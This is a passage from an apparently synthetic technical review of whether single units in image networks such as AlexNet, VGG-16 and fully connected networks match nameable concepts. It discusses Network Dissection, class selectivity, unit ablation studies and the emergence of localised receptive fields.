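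Oikarinen and colleagues use a unit that responds to pets to explain the problem. Of six pictures, the unit is active for two dogs and a cat but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The description "pet" gets an IoU of 1, while "dog" gets 0.67 and "animal" gets 0.5. A simpler measure, the share of strongly activating pictures that fit the description, gives 1 to both "pet" and "animal", so it can't detect a description that is too broad. They regard passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for a good measure.

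### Do people accept the labels?

Bau and colleagues checked the program's labels against human judgement for each layer of an AlexNet trained on the scene photographs of Places205 rather than on ImageNet.

The human descriptions came from the earlier study by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, in which workers wrote three phrases for each unit. Other people then judged whether the phrase chosen for each unit was valid, and a unit counted as interpretable if they accepted it. A further test compared the human phrases with the program's labels for these interpretable units only. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 15 images with the strongly activating patches highlighted and answered yes or no to whether a given phrase described most of the patches. They didn't know whether a person or the program had supplied the phrase.

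| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Share of the layer | 59% | 49% | 64% | 67% | 76% |
| of which colours and textures | 55 | 98 | 108 | 91 | 35 |
| of which objects and parts | 2 | 22 | 122 | 144 | 130 |
| of which materials and scenes | 0 | 6 | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Human phrase accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
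| Program's label accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The top rows are based on what people could name, not on the IoU score. From conv1 to conv5, colours and textures fall from 96% to 18% of the interpretable units, while objects and parts rise from 4% to 67%. The program's labels show the same shift, both in this network and in the AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

The share of interpretable units is highest in conv5, but this may partly reflect how people use words. Bau and colleagues suggest that people recognise and agree on objects and parts more easily than the shapes and textures of the lower layers. For example, a conv1 filter for stripes at a certain angle is simple to describe mathematically, but two people may well choose different words for it.

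Broden has the same difficulty, which is why the program did worst in conv1. Its colour and texture labels described only a minority of the units there well. The program and the people sometimes described the same pattern differently. For one conv4 unit, the program chose "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and for another it chose "chequered" where they had written "windows".

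The 71% for conv5 is probably too high, for two reasons. It leaves out the 62 units that people had already found uninterpretable, including any that the program labelled confidently but wrongly. Raters also judged the labels only on strongly activating patches, so a label that was too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to pets, would have passed.

### A second network, and switching units off

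A unit can match a concept without the network using that unit to recognise anything. To find out whether a network uses such units, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a revised version of the method to VGG-16 in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. VGG-16 is a deeper network, with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and it had been trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

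The revised method keeps the top 1% of responses instead of the top 0.5%. It also replaces Broden's hand-made labels with those of a second neural network, the one from *Unified Perceptual Parsing*, which marks up to 1,825 concepts in each photograph. This allows the program to use any photographs, but a unit's score then measures its agreement with the second network's outlines, which are far from perfect. Against human labels, that network has an average IoU of 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts.

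The 512 units in the last convolutional layer together matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, again with a cut-off of 0.04. These figures count distinct concepts, and several units may match the same one. The units two layers earlier matched 25 parts but only 28 object classes.

A unit can be useful despite a low IoU, as unit 150 in the last layer shows. Its best match was "airplane", with an IoU of only 0.09. Bau and colleagues used the unit's highest response to distinguish ImageNet photographs of airliners and warplanes from all other photographs. They got 85.6% right, with the two groups weighted equally, compared with 50% for guessing. The scene network's training labels did not include airplanes, though they did include airfields, hangars and runways.

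Bau and colleagues tested what the units contribute by setting the output of selected units to zero, without retraining the network. They then measured how accurately the network distinguished each kind of scene from all the others, a test on which chance is 50%. For ski resorts, the four units whose individual removal reduced accuracy the most matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Ski resort against the rest | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
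|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Across all 365 scenes, removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by 3.6 percentage points. Bau and colleagues chose the units using training photographs and measured the effect on new ones, so they didn't pick units that happened to matter for the test images. They also found that units important to many scenes matched concepts better than units important to one scene or none.

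Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ran similar experiments on AlexNet in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removing single units from a version trained on the 365 scenes. Removing conv5 unit 115, whose top images show beds, lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half of the conv5 units, removal lowered accuracy on at least one kind of scene by over 10 points. Removing a unit with a higher IoU tended to cause a larger loss on the worst-affected scene, though the link was weaker than for class selectivity.

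*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* argues that these losses are unconvincing. Up to 37 units match "airplane" in ResNet, a later network, and according to the review, removing all of them would probably make the network only slightly worse at detecting airplanes. The 2020 results weaken this argument, since removing 20 units was enough to bring recognition of a scene close to chance. They don't fully refute it, because Bau and colleagues chose those units by how much removing them hurt recognition and looked at their labels afterwards. A test of the review's prediction would remove every unit with a given label and then measure how well the network detects that concept.

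Bau and colleagues ran a similar test on a generator, a network that produces pictures of churches from random numbers. When they removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees, the number of tree pixels in the generated pictures fell by 53.3% and the buildings stayed the same. In this case, the label predicted what the units did. But these units help to produce trees, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a classifier, which has to recognise them.

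### What the method leaves out

Network Dissection in its current form can't score fc6 or fc7 because it needs a map of each unit's responses. Bau and colleagues scored only convolutional layers, in AlexNet and in other networks, and the removal experiments also used only convolutional units. As in the earlier naming study, the counts therefore show that many convolutional units match nameable concepts, but not that convolutional units do so more often than fully connected ones.

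The scores also depend on which concepts Broden labels. Zhou, Bau and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of something a unit might detect but Broden doesn't label. A unit for one particular kind of chair leg would overlap with only a small part of the area labelled "chair", so it might fail despite being more precise than the label. The method also tests units one at a time, so it misses a concept that several units represent together.

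All of these make the counts too low. By contrast, giving each unit only its best label hides its other responses. *CoSy* (2024), a later method for evaluating descriptions of units, lists this among the limits of Network Dissection. The unit that Girshick and colleagues found, which responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots, could be labelled simply as a dog detector. Gale and colleagues used other measures to examine units that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors.

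One way to adapt the score to fully connected layers is to compute it over whole images instead of pixels. Oikarinen and colleagues treat IoU as a comparison between two lists, one recording where the unit is active and the other where the concept is present, and the entries can be either pixels or images. An fc6 neuron could then be scored. For a fair comparison, conv5 units would also need to be scored with one number per image, so their scores would no longer reflect whether they respond in the right place.

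The other way is to give fc6 a spatial map of responses by rewriting it as a convolutional layer and running the network on larger images. On the 384 by 384 pixel version of Broden, fc6 would produce a 5 by 5 grid. But each response would depend on a region up to 355 pixels wide, almost the whole image, so the grid would give little information about where the concept was.

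## How fully connected units compare

Network Dissection requires a map of responses, so comparing conv5 directly with the fully connected layers requires measures that work with one number per image. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale and colleagues applied several such measures to a single AlexNet. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then scored 233 of the 256 units in conv5, 2,738 of the 4,096 in fc6, and 2,239 of the 4,096 in fc7.

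### Four ways to score a unit

Each score describes how well a unit separates one of the network's 1,000 output categories from the other 999.

To measure a unit's precision, Gale and colleagues took the 60 photographs that activated it most strongly and calculated the share that came from a single ImageNet category. In the earlier naming study by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, workers could pick any theme for a unit's top 60 images, such as stripes or legs.

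The class selectivity index uses all the photographs. If $\mu_A$ is the unit's average response to category $A$ and $\mu_{\neg A}$ is its average response to everything else, the index is

$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

for the category with the highest average. It is 0 if the unit responds equally to all categories on average, and 1 if it responds only to $A$. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had adapted it from neuroscience.

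Recall at perfect precision is based on the category of the photograph that activates a unit most strongly. The score is the share of that category's photographs that activate the unit more than any photograph from another category does. A score of 1 means that all of the category's photographs do.

Informedness is the share of a category's photographs that activate a unit above some threshold (the hit rate) minus the share of all other photographs that do (the false alarm rate). Gale and colleagues used the category and threshold that gave the largest difference.

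Suppose a unit's responses are 9, 8, 3 and 0 for four photographs of butterflies, and 5, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 for six other photographs.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision over the top 3 | 2 of the 3 strongest responses (9, 8, 5) are to butterflies | 0.67 |
| Class selectivity index | (5 − 1) / (5 + 1) | 0.67 |
| Recall at perfect precision | 2 of the 4 butterflies come before the 5 | 0.50 |
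| Informedness, with a threshold of 2 | 3/4 − 1/6 | 0.58 |

### Class selectivity is higher in fc6 and fc7

On the class selectivity index, the fully connected layers come out well ahead.

| | conv5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average index | 0.491 | 0.844 | 0.848 |
| Ratio of $\mu_A$ to $\mu_{\neg A}$ at that index | 2.9 | 11.8 | 12.2 |
| Average index for the second-best category | 0.464 | 0.821 | 0.831 |
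| Highest index of any unit | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Highest precision of any unit (top 100 images) | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The last two rows exaggerate the difference, because the best of 2,738 units will usually beat the best of 233 even if the two layers are equally good. The averages aren't biased by the number of units.

A high index doesn't mean a unit specialises in one category, since the second-best category scores almost as high. Unit 0 of fc7 has an index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but orangutans are the most common category among its top images, at 14%. The fc6 unit with the highest index, 0.93, has only one image from its supposed category among its top 100.

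Gale and colleagues trace such cases to the zeros that the ReLU produces. If a unit outputs zero for nearly every photograph, $\mu_{\neg A}$ is tiny, and a few responses within one category are enough to raise the index. A unit that responds to only one photograph has an index of 1. By contrast, a unit that responds strongly to everything, but slightly more strongly to every member of one category, can have an index of 0.06 even though all its top images come from that category.

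The zeros may also favour fc6 and fc7 over conv5. A conv5 unit has 169 responses per photograph, and Gale and colleagues don't specify how they turned these into one number. If they took the largest, an unrelated photograph had 169 chances to activate the unit. If each position had an independent 5% chance of activating it, the largest response would be zero for fewer than one photograph in 5,000. If they took the average, the background of each photograph contributed to both $\mu_A$ and $\mu_{\neg A}$ and made them more alike. Either choice would tend to lower conv5's index, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

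### The Monarch butterfly unit

Unit 1199 of fc6 looks like an object detector. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show Monarch butterflies, which is well above the 75% precision threshold that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used. Its class selectivity index is 0.92.

But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch butterflies in the collection. Another 72 don't activate the unit at all. Responses to Monarchs are spread from 0 to 95, with an average of 39. An index of 0.92 implies an average response of about 1.6 to everything else. The name "Monarch butterfly" therefore describes the unit's average behaviour well, but it is a poor guide to the unit's response to a particular photograph. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other categories.

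They also report that over 99% of the photographs that activate the unit above its best threshold are false alarms. They report the same figure for the unit with the highest informedness in the network (0.91), which also prefers Monarchs. They found no unit for which the share of false alarms was below 96%.

Most of this comes from the rarity of butterflies in the collection. The figure is not the false alarm rate in the definition of informedness, which is the share of non-butterflies above the threshold. It is the share of photographs above the threshold that are not butterflies. With hit rate $h$, false alarm rate $f$, 1,241 butterflies and 720,295 other photographs, that share is

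$$\frac{720{,}295\,f}{720{,}295\,f + 1{,}241\,h}$$

Even if a unit fires on every butterfly photograph and only 1% of the other photographs, about 85% of the photographs it fires on contain no butterfly.

| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Wrong firings in this collection | Wrong firings if half the photographs were butterflies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 37% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 1% | 85% | 1% |
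| 100% | 9% | 98% | 8% |
| Any | Equal to the hit rate | 99.8% | 50% |

The third row is the worst case for the unit with an informedness of 0.91. Its hit rate can't exceed 100%, so its false alarm rate can't exceed 9%, and at most 98% of its firings can be wrong. Unit 1199 has an informedness of 0.82 and a hit rate of at most 94%, because it doesn't respond to 72 of the butterflies. Its false alarm rate is therefore at most about 12%, and at most 98.7% of its firings can be wrong. The published "over 99%" is slightly too high for both units, and it makes them sound much less informative than they are, because a unit that fired at random would be wrong 99.8% of the time.

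Recall at perfect precision supports Gale and colleagues' scepticism more strongly. The highest score in the network was 0.08, for unit 255 of fc7, another unit that prefers Monarchs. The measure is harsh, because a single photograph from another category, out of 720,000, ends the count. But the results were similar when they allowed 5% of the photographs to come from other categories. No hidden unit they examined could serve as an output unit.

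### What people saw in the synthetic images

Gale and colleagues tested units in both convolutional and fully connected layers. They made synthetic images for each unit, using a second network as an image generator to keep the images realistic. For each unit, five or six volunteers looked for a common object, animal or place in the images.

| | conv5 | fc6 | fc8 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units shown | 256 | 2,048 | 995 |
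| "Yes" responses | 21.7% | 21.0% | 71.2% |
| Units with at least 80% "yes" | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| Of these, agreement on the name | 89.5% | 80.4% | 96.5% |
| Of these, name matches the most activating photograph | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |
| Of these, name matches the category with the highest index | 0% | 18.9% | 94.6% |

Conv5 and fc6 differ by less than the margins of error on the first two percentages. On this test, people found convolutional units no more interpretable than fully connected ones.

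The output layer indicates how strict the test is. Training assigns each fc8 unit a category, yet only 59.3% of these units reached 80%. That share is a fairer benchmark for the hidden layers than 100%, although they still fall far short of 59.3%.

The bottom row shows that class selectivity has little to do with naming. For example, volunteers saw dogs in the images for conv5 unit 183, and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but its category with the highest index was "monitor". Only about 11 conv5 units reached 80%, so the percentages in the last three rows are rough for that layer, but none of those units had a name that matched the category with the highest index.

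### Why conv5 did so much better under Network Dissection

In the Network Dissection study, people accepted names for 76% of conv5 units, compared with 4.3% here. Several differences between the studies contribute to the gap.

Gale and colleagues counted only objects, animals and places. This restriction explains less than one might expect, because object and part units alone made up 51% of conv5 in the earlier study. However, that network was trained on scenes, and in the naming study scene training produced more object detectors than ImageNet training did.

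The images also differed. Earlier raters saw real photographs with the activating patches highlighted, while Gale and colleagues' volunteers saw whole synthetic images. In Borowski and colleagues' test, photographs helped people only modestly more than synthetic images.

Finally, the tests differ greatly in how strict they are. Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. In the earlier human test, people judged a phrase that someone had already written, but here at least four out of five people had to see a common object without any hint of what it might be.

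Gale and colleagues tested the "bus" labels that Network Dissection gave to units in two later convolutional networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They measured the units' responses to 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them from the three bus categories. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, 25 units had the label. The one with the highest IoU had an average response of 72.5 to buses and 22.8 to other photographs, but the 100 photographs that activated it most included no buses. The best of the 25 units by this measure had 58.

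These units are poor bus detectors by the standard of a classifier, but the best unit's 58% is almost 200 times the 0.3% expected by chance. A unit can have a high IoU for buses and still respond more strongly to something else, because most of its mask can fall outside the buses. Neither result shows how conv5 compares with fc6, since Network Dissection didn't score fc6 and Gale and colleagues didn't show people real photographs for either layer.

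### Networks with no convolution at all

Activation maximisation was first used on fully connected networks. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) tested it on deep belief networks, which learn a probability model of their inputs, and stacked denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore deliberately corrupted inputs. Both kinds of network had three hidden layers and were trained one layer at a time, without labels. The inputs were handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or patches of natural photographs of 12 by 12 pixels.

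Erhan and colleagues ran the procedure from nine random images for each unit, holding the image's overall contrast fixed. Most starts led to roughly the same picture. For some third-layer units trained on digits, the pictures resembled digits. In networks trained on natural image patches, the pictures showed gratings for second-layer units of the deep belief network and corners for second- and third-layer units of the autoencoder. Each picture also activated its own unit much more than most other units. Erhan and colleagues concluded that single units could be interpreted, which they called counter-intuitive.

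The method failed when they enlarged the patches to 20 by 20 pixels, because different starting points no longer led to the same picture. They suspected that the larger patches were too varied for a higher unit to be summarised simply. They expected convolutional versions to give good visualisations even for large images, which is an early form of the belief that convolution helps, but they didn't test this. Only they judged the pictures.

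Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, used a much stricter criterion. They counted a hidden unit only if its responses to one category were all higher, or all lower, than its responses to every other category, by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained small fully connected networks with one hidden layer to sort artificial strings of 500 ones and zeros into ten categories. Each category had its own block of 50 ones, and the rest of the string was random.

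Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden units passed. This is a low share, but random responses would practically never produce even one such unit: with 50 of 500 strings in a category, the probability is about $4 \times 10^{-71}$. The share depended heavily on the task:

- With the usual output code of one unit per category, very few units passed. The higher counts came from networks whose outputs spread each category over 50 units.
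- Switching off part of a category's block at random reduced the count, which reached zero when about 40% of the ones were missing.
- Fewer training examples gave more such units, and so did sparser random parts.

The block of ones directly marks the category, whereas raw pixels contain no comparable marker. Gale, Martin and Bowers suggested that in a deep network such units might therefore appear in the middle and higher layers, after earlier layers have extracted common features, but not in the layer just before the output. When Gale and colleagues applied a similar criterion to AlexNet two years later, they found no such units in conv5, fc6 or fc7.

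*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* describes earlier work in which Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found units that responded to a single letter or word in recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves. These units appeared when the network had to hold several words in memory at once, but not when it learned words one at a time. A network that keeps several items active together may need separate units to avoid confusing them, whereas AlexNet handles one photograph at a time. But the 2018 networks also handled one item at a time and still developed such units, so holding several items in memory can't be the only cause.

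Fully connected networks can therefore have interpretable units, at least on small images and artificial data. The number seems to depend on the inputs, the output code and the training.

### Depth, width and dropout

These factors complicate the comparison within AlexNet, where fc6 and fc7 differ from conv5 in more than their connections.

The fully connected units are closer to the output than the convolutional units, and class selectivity rises with depth even between layers of the same type. Morcos and colleagues found this in an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and in a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet. Some of the rise in selectivity from 0.491 in conv5 to 0.844 in fc6 might therefore have occurred even if fc6 had been a sixth convolutional layer.

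The fully connected layers are also 16 times as wide as conv5. A wider layer has room for units that each serve a few categories, but increasing the width may not always have the same effect. In the artificial task, the share of units that passed was highest with 500 hidden units and fell in larger layers.

A third difference is dropout, which AlexNet uses only in fc6 and fc7. Gale, Martin and Bowers trained their networks more than 200 times at each of several dropout rates and counted the units that passed.

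| Dropout rate | 0% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of units | 18.4 | 16.1 | 20.7 | 34.5 | 73.8 |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 24.5 |

They suggest that a unit for one category protects against this kind of noise, because dropout usually leaves any given unit active, and that several copies of the unit protect even better. But AlexNet's dropout rate is 50%, and at that rate the increase was only about 12%. If the result carries over to photographs, dropout explains little of the difference between conv5 and fc6.

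The last difference is that fc6 takes its input from conv5, which no adjustment to the scores can correct for. A Monarch unit in fc6, for example, may be selective because convolutional units respond to wing patterns and colours.

A cleaner test would train a fully connected network and a convolutional network on the same images and score their hidden units the same way. No published study seems to have done this. Morcos and colleagues came closest by applying one index to both designs, but they trained the fully connected network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used the index to test whether selective units matter to a network and didn't compare how selective the two designs were.

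### Do networks need class-selective units?

Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error increased. If a network relied mainly on selective units, removing them should increase the error most. In the fully connected network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in error was only 0.095. In the convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to increase the error less. The early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship.

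In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020), Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a fully connected layer in two convolutional networks. Removing a selective unit slightly improved performance, while removing unselective ones made it significantly worse. Yet the networks did best with a mixture of both kinds.

These results are consistent with the AlexNet experiments by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, in which removing one conv5 unit also hardly changed overall accuracy, though it badly damaged recognition of a few kinds of scene. A unit can matter a great deal for 3 categories out of 365 without affecting the average much. Removal experiments can also miss a unit's contribution if other units duplicate it. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), an experiment that removed many units together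 suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out a more basic limitation. Removing a unit from a finished network shows what happens when the network loses something it had come to depend on. It can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. They therefore changed the training itself by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

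$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the class selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity, and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. All three networks were convolutional.

| Network and images | Change in average index | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.6% to 53.6% |
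| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 2.5 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 20 | Down about 2% |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 10 | Down about 1% |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value they tried, and a strong reward reduced ResNet18's accuracy to about 25%.

A network could remain selective despite the penalty if the same selectivity were spread over several units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective weighted mixture of units. Its selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply been spread across units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the mixture's selectivity stayed about the same, probably because those layers are so close to the output.

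When comparing architectures, the wide range of the class selectivity index matters more than the accuracy figures. A convolutional network with the same connections and training images can have an average index of 0.35 or 0.12 at similar accuracy, so a difference in class selectivity between two networks could easily come from a detail of training rather than from architecture. For example, Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a technique introduced after AlexNet that rescales each unit's responses during training, substantially lowered class selectivity in their CIFAR-10 networks.

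Selectivity can matter early in training even if it is low at the end. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning during the first few passes through the training images. Selectivity also affects how networks handle altered images. Meta AI's (2020) summary of work by Leavitt and Morcos reports that less selective networks handled blur and noise better but were easier to fool with deliberately manipulated images.

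These results don't show that networks can do without nameable units. A unit for wheels or stripes has low class selectivity, and Morcos and colleagues didn't measure selectivity for such features, though others have. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity*, scored units for colour as well as category, and their method picked out a red-mushroom unit in the fourth convolutional layer of VGG-M. Leavitt and Morcos also cite a 2018 study by Ukita, who removed units from convolutional networks according to how strongly they preferred edges at a particular angle. Removing the units with strong preferences reduced accuracy more than removing the others, the opposite of what Morcos and colleagues had found for categories in their CIFAR-10 network.

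## Local connections

A conv1 neuron in AlexNet receives 363 numbers from a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, which is large enough for an edge, a few stripes or a blob of colour, but too small for an object such as a dog. Convolutional units may be easy to name because a neuron with such a small input can learn only simple patterns. Later layers then combine neighbouring responses into corners, parts and finally objects, and if each step starts from something nameable, its result may be nameable too. By contrast, a first-layer neuron in a fully connected network receives all 154,587 numbers in the image and could respond to a pattern spread over the whole picture.

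The argument is plausible but incomplete, because a small patch limits the size of a pattern without making it simple. Most possible settings of 363 weights look like coloured noise that nobody could name, so something about the images or the training must favour edges and blobs. One way to find out how much local connections matter is to examine what fully connected networks learn, since their neurons aren't restricted to a small area of the image.

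### Artificial images with sharp edges

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden neurons to sort artificial images of 28 by 28 pixels into two classes. The classes differ only in how quickly the image varies from place to place. To make an image, they drew a smooth random pattern $z$ in which the correlation between two pixels at distance $d$ is $e^{-(d/\xi)^2}$. The length $\xi$ was 2.8 pixels in one class and 5.6 in the other, so two pixels three steps apart had a correlation of 0.32 or 0.75. They then sharpened the pattern:

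$$x_{ij} = \frac{\psi(g\,z_{ij})}{Z(g)}$$

The function $\psi$ is S-shaped and levels off at −1 and 1, and $Z(g)$ keeps the overall contrast fixed. A large gain $g$ pushes most pixels towards one of two values, which produces light and dark regions with sharp edges between them.

The network classified over 98% of the images correctly. About half of its hidden neurons ended up with weights close to zero outside one small region, and these neurons responded to the class with the longer correlations. The weights of the other neurons formed wave patterns across the whole image, and those neurons responded to the other class.

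To measure how localised a neuron's weights $w_1, \dots, w_D$ are, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which comes from physics:

$$\mathrm{IPR}(\mathbf{w}) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{D} w_i^4}{\big(\sum_{i=1}^{D} w_i^2\big)^2}$$

If $n$ weights have the same size $a$ and the others are zero, the IPR is $na^4/(na^2)^2 = 1/n$. These are the values for some simple patterns on a 28 by 28 image:

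| Pattern of weights | IPR |
|---|---|
| One pixel | 1 |
| 9 equal weights | 0.11 |
| 121 equal weights (as many as in an 11 by 11 patch) | 0.0083 |
| Random weights from a bell curve | about 0.0038 |
| One regular wave across the image | about 0.0019 |
| 784 equal weights | 0.0013 |

The IPR doesn't depend on where the pixels are. Nine pixels scattered over the image score 0.11, the same as a 3 by 3 block, so a high score shows that a neuron uses few pixels but not that they are next to each other. The IPR also doesn't measure how easy a pattern is to name. A wave across the whole image scores lower than random noise, even though most people could describe the wave as "diagonal stripes" and would find no pattern to name in the noise.

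Ingrosso and Goldt then tested which property of the images makes the weights localise. They trained the same network on images drawn from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve extended to many pixels at once) with the same correlation between every pair of pixels as the sharpened images. These images look blurred. The network classified them slightly less accurately, and none of its neurons became localised. All the weights formed waves, and the IPR stayed near zero throughout training. Small receptive fields in this network therefore come from the relations among several pixels at once that sharp edges create, not from pairwise correlations alone.

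In a one-dimensional version of the task, with rows of 100 pixels, Ingrosso and Goldt compared the localised weights with the filters of a small convolutional network. They varied the filter width from 9 to 59 pixels. The filters kept much the same shape at every width, and they strongly resembled the weights of the fully connected network. In this task, at least, local wiring doesn't determine what a neuron learns, since neurons with and without it arrive at the same pattern. (The fully connected network also learned copies of the pattern at many positions, which convolution gets from weight sharing.)

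### Why the weights gather in one place

Ingrosso and Goldt analysed the effect in a simplified network with a single neuron. They split the average change in its weights during training into a part that depends on correlations between pairs of pixels and a part that depends on correlations among four pixels that the pairwise correlations don't account for. When they kept both parts, the weights became more localised as the gain increased. When they kept only the pairwise part, the IPR was negligible at every gain.

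Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out a more exact account for one ReLU neuron. Early in training, and for images with many pixels, its weights change approximately as

$$\frac{d\mathbf{w}}{dt} = \frac{\tau}{2}\,\big[\varphi(\mathbf{u}) - S\,\mathbf{w}\big], \qquad S = \Sigma_0+\Sigma_1, \qquad \mathbf{u} = \frac{\Sigma_1\mathbf{w}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\Sigma_1\mathbf{w}}}$$

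$\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ contain the covariances between pixels in the two classes, and $\tau$ sets the speed. In $\mathbf{u}$, multiplying by $\Sigma_1$ mixes each weight with its neighbours because nearby pixels are correlated. The division fixes the overall scale. The function $\varphi$ then acts on each entry of $\mathbf{u}$ separately. The term $S\,\mathbf{w}$ mainly keeps the weights from growing without limit, so the shape of the weights depends on $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ rises faster than a straight line, weights in a neighbourhood where they happen to start slightly larger grow faster than the others, and the large weights become concentrated there. If it rises more slowly, larger weights no longer outgrow the others, and the result is a wave or a flat pattern.

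Whether weights localise depends on how a single pixel's values are distributed, particularly on their excess kurtosis. For pixel values $x$ that average zero, this is the average of $x^4$ divided by the square of the average of $x^2$, minus 3. It is 0 for a bell curve and −2, the lowest possible value, for pixels that are always −1 or 1. Lufkin and colleagues predicted that weights localise when the excess kurtosis is sufficiently negative and don't when it is sufficiently positive.

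In simulations with 30 random starts for each setting, the IPR was close to 1 when excess kurtosis was negative and close to 0 when it was positive, as predicted. In another test, the equation gave the exact position of the largest weight in 26 of 28 runs. Networks with ten hidden neurons followed the same pattern. However, when the output weights could also change, some neurons failed to localise even on images with negative excess kurtosis.

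Lufkin and colleagues also proved that the neuron's weights settle into waves for a broad family of input distributions whose contours of equal probability are ellipses. Many of these distributions are far from Gaussian, so the earlier result does not mean that any non-Gaussian input will produce localized weights.

The theory explains why a neuron might respond to one place in an image, but not why it would respond most strongly to an edge at a particular angle. Lufkin and colleagues point out that their networks don't develop selectivity for orientation, which many of AlexNet's conv1 filters have and which is much of what makes those filters easy to name. Both studies also used artificial images, so they show that fully connected networks can localise without help, but not that they do so on photographs.

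### Two claims about photographs

Two claims about fully connected networks trained on photographs seem to conflict. Ingrosso and Goldt write that earlier fully connected image classifiers had developed none of the hallmarks of convolution without specially designed regularisation (additions to training that restrain the weights). Olah and colleagues write that a fully connected network trained on a visual task learns Gabor filters in its first layer, at many positions, angles and sizes. A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fade towards its edges, so it is localised and easy to name. Olah and colleagues present this claim as background and give no experiment for it.

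Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, offers evidence closer to the first claim. He trained a wide fully connected network on small images such as those of CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, the first-layer weights were dense, meaning each neuron used pixels from all over the image. But weights for neighbouring pixels tended to have similar values, so the patterns weren't pure noise.

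He then trained the same network with a method called β-LASSO, which removes weak connections as training proceeds. Each step has two parts:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\big(\nabla f(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta)\big), \qquad \text{then } \theta_i \leftarrow 0 \text{ if } |\theta_i| < \beta\lambda$$

The first part is an ordinary training step with step size $\eta$ on the error $f$, plus a constant pull of strength $\lambda$ on every weight $\theta_i$ towards zero. The second part deletes any weight below the threshold $\beta\lambda$, so a weight remains only if it reduces the error enough to offset the pull.

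The surviving weights of each neuron lay close together in the image. The method does not use the positions of pixels, and shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not affect its accuracy. The locality must therefore come from the photographs, in which nearby pixels are most useful together. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) reports that repeatedly deleting the smallest weights has a similar effect on fully connected networks.

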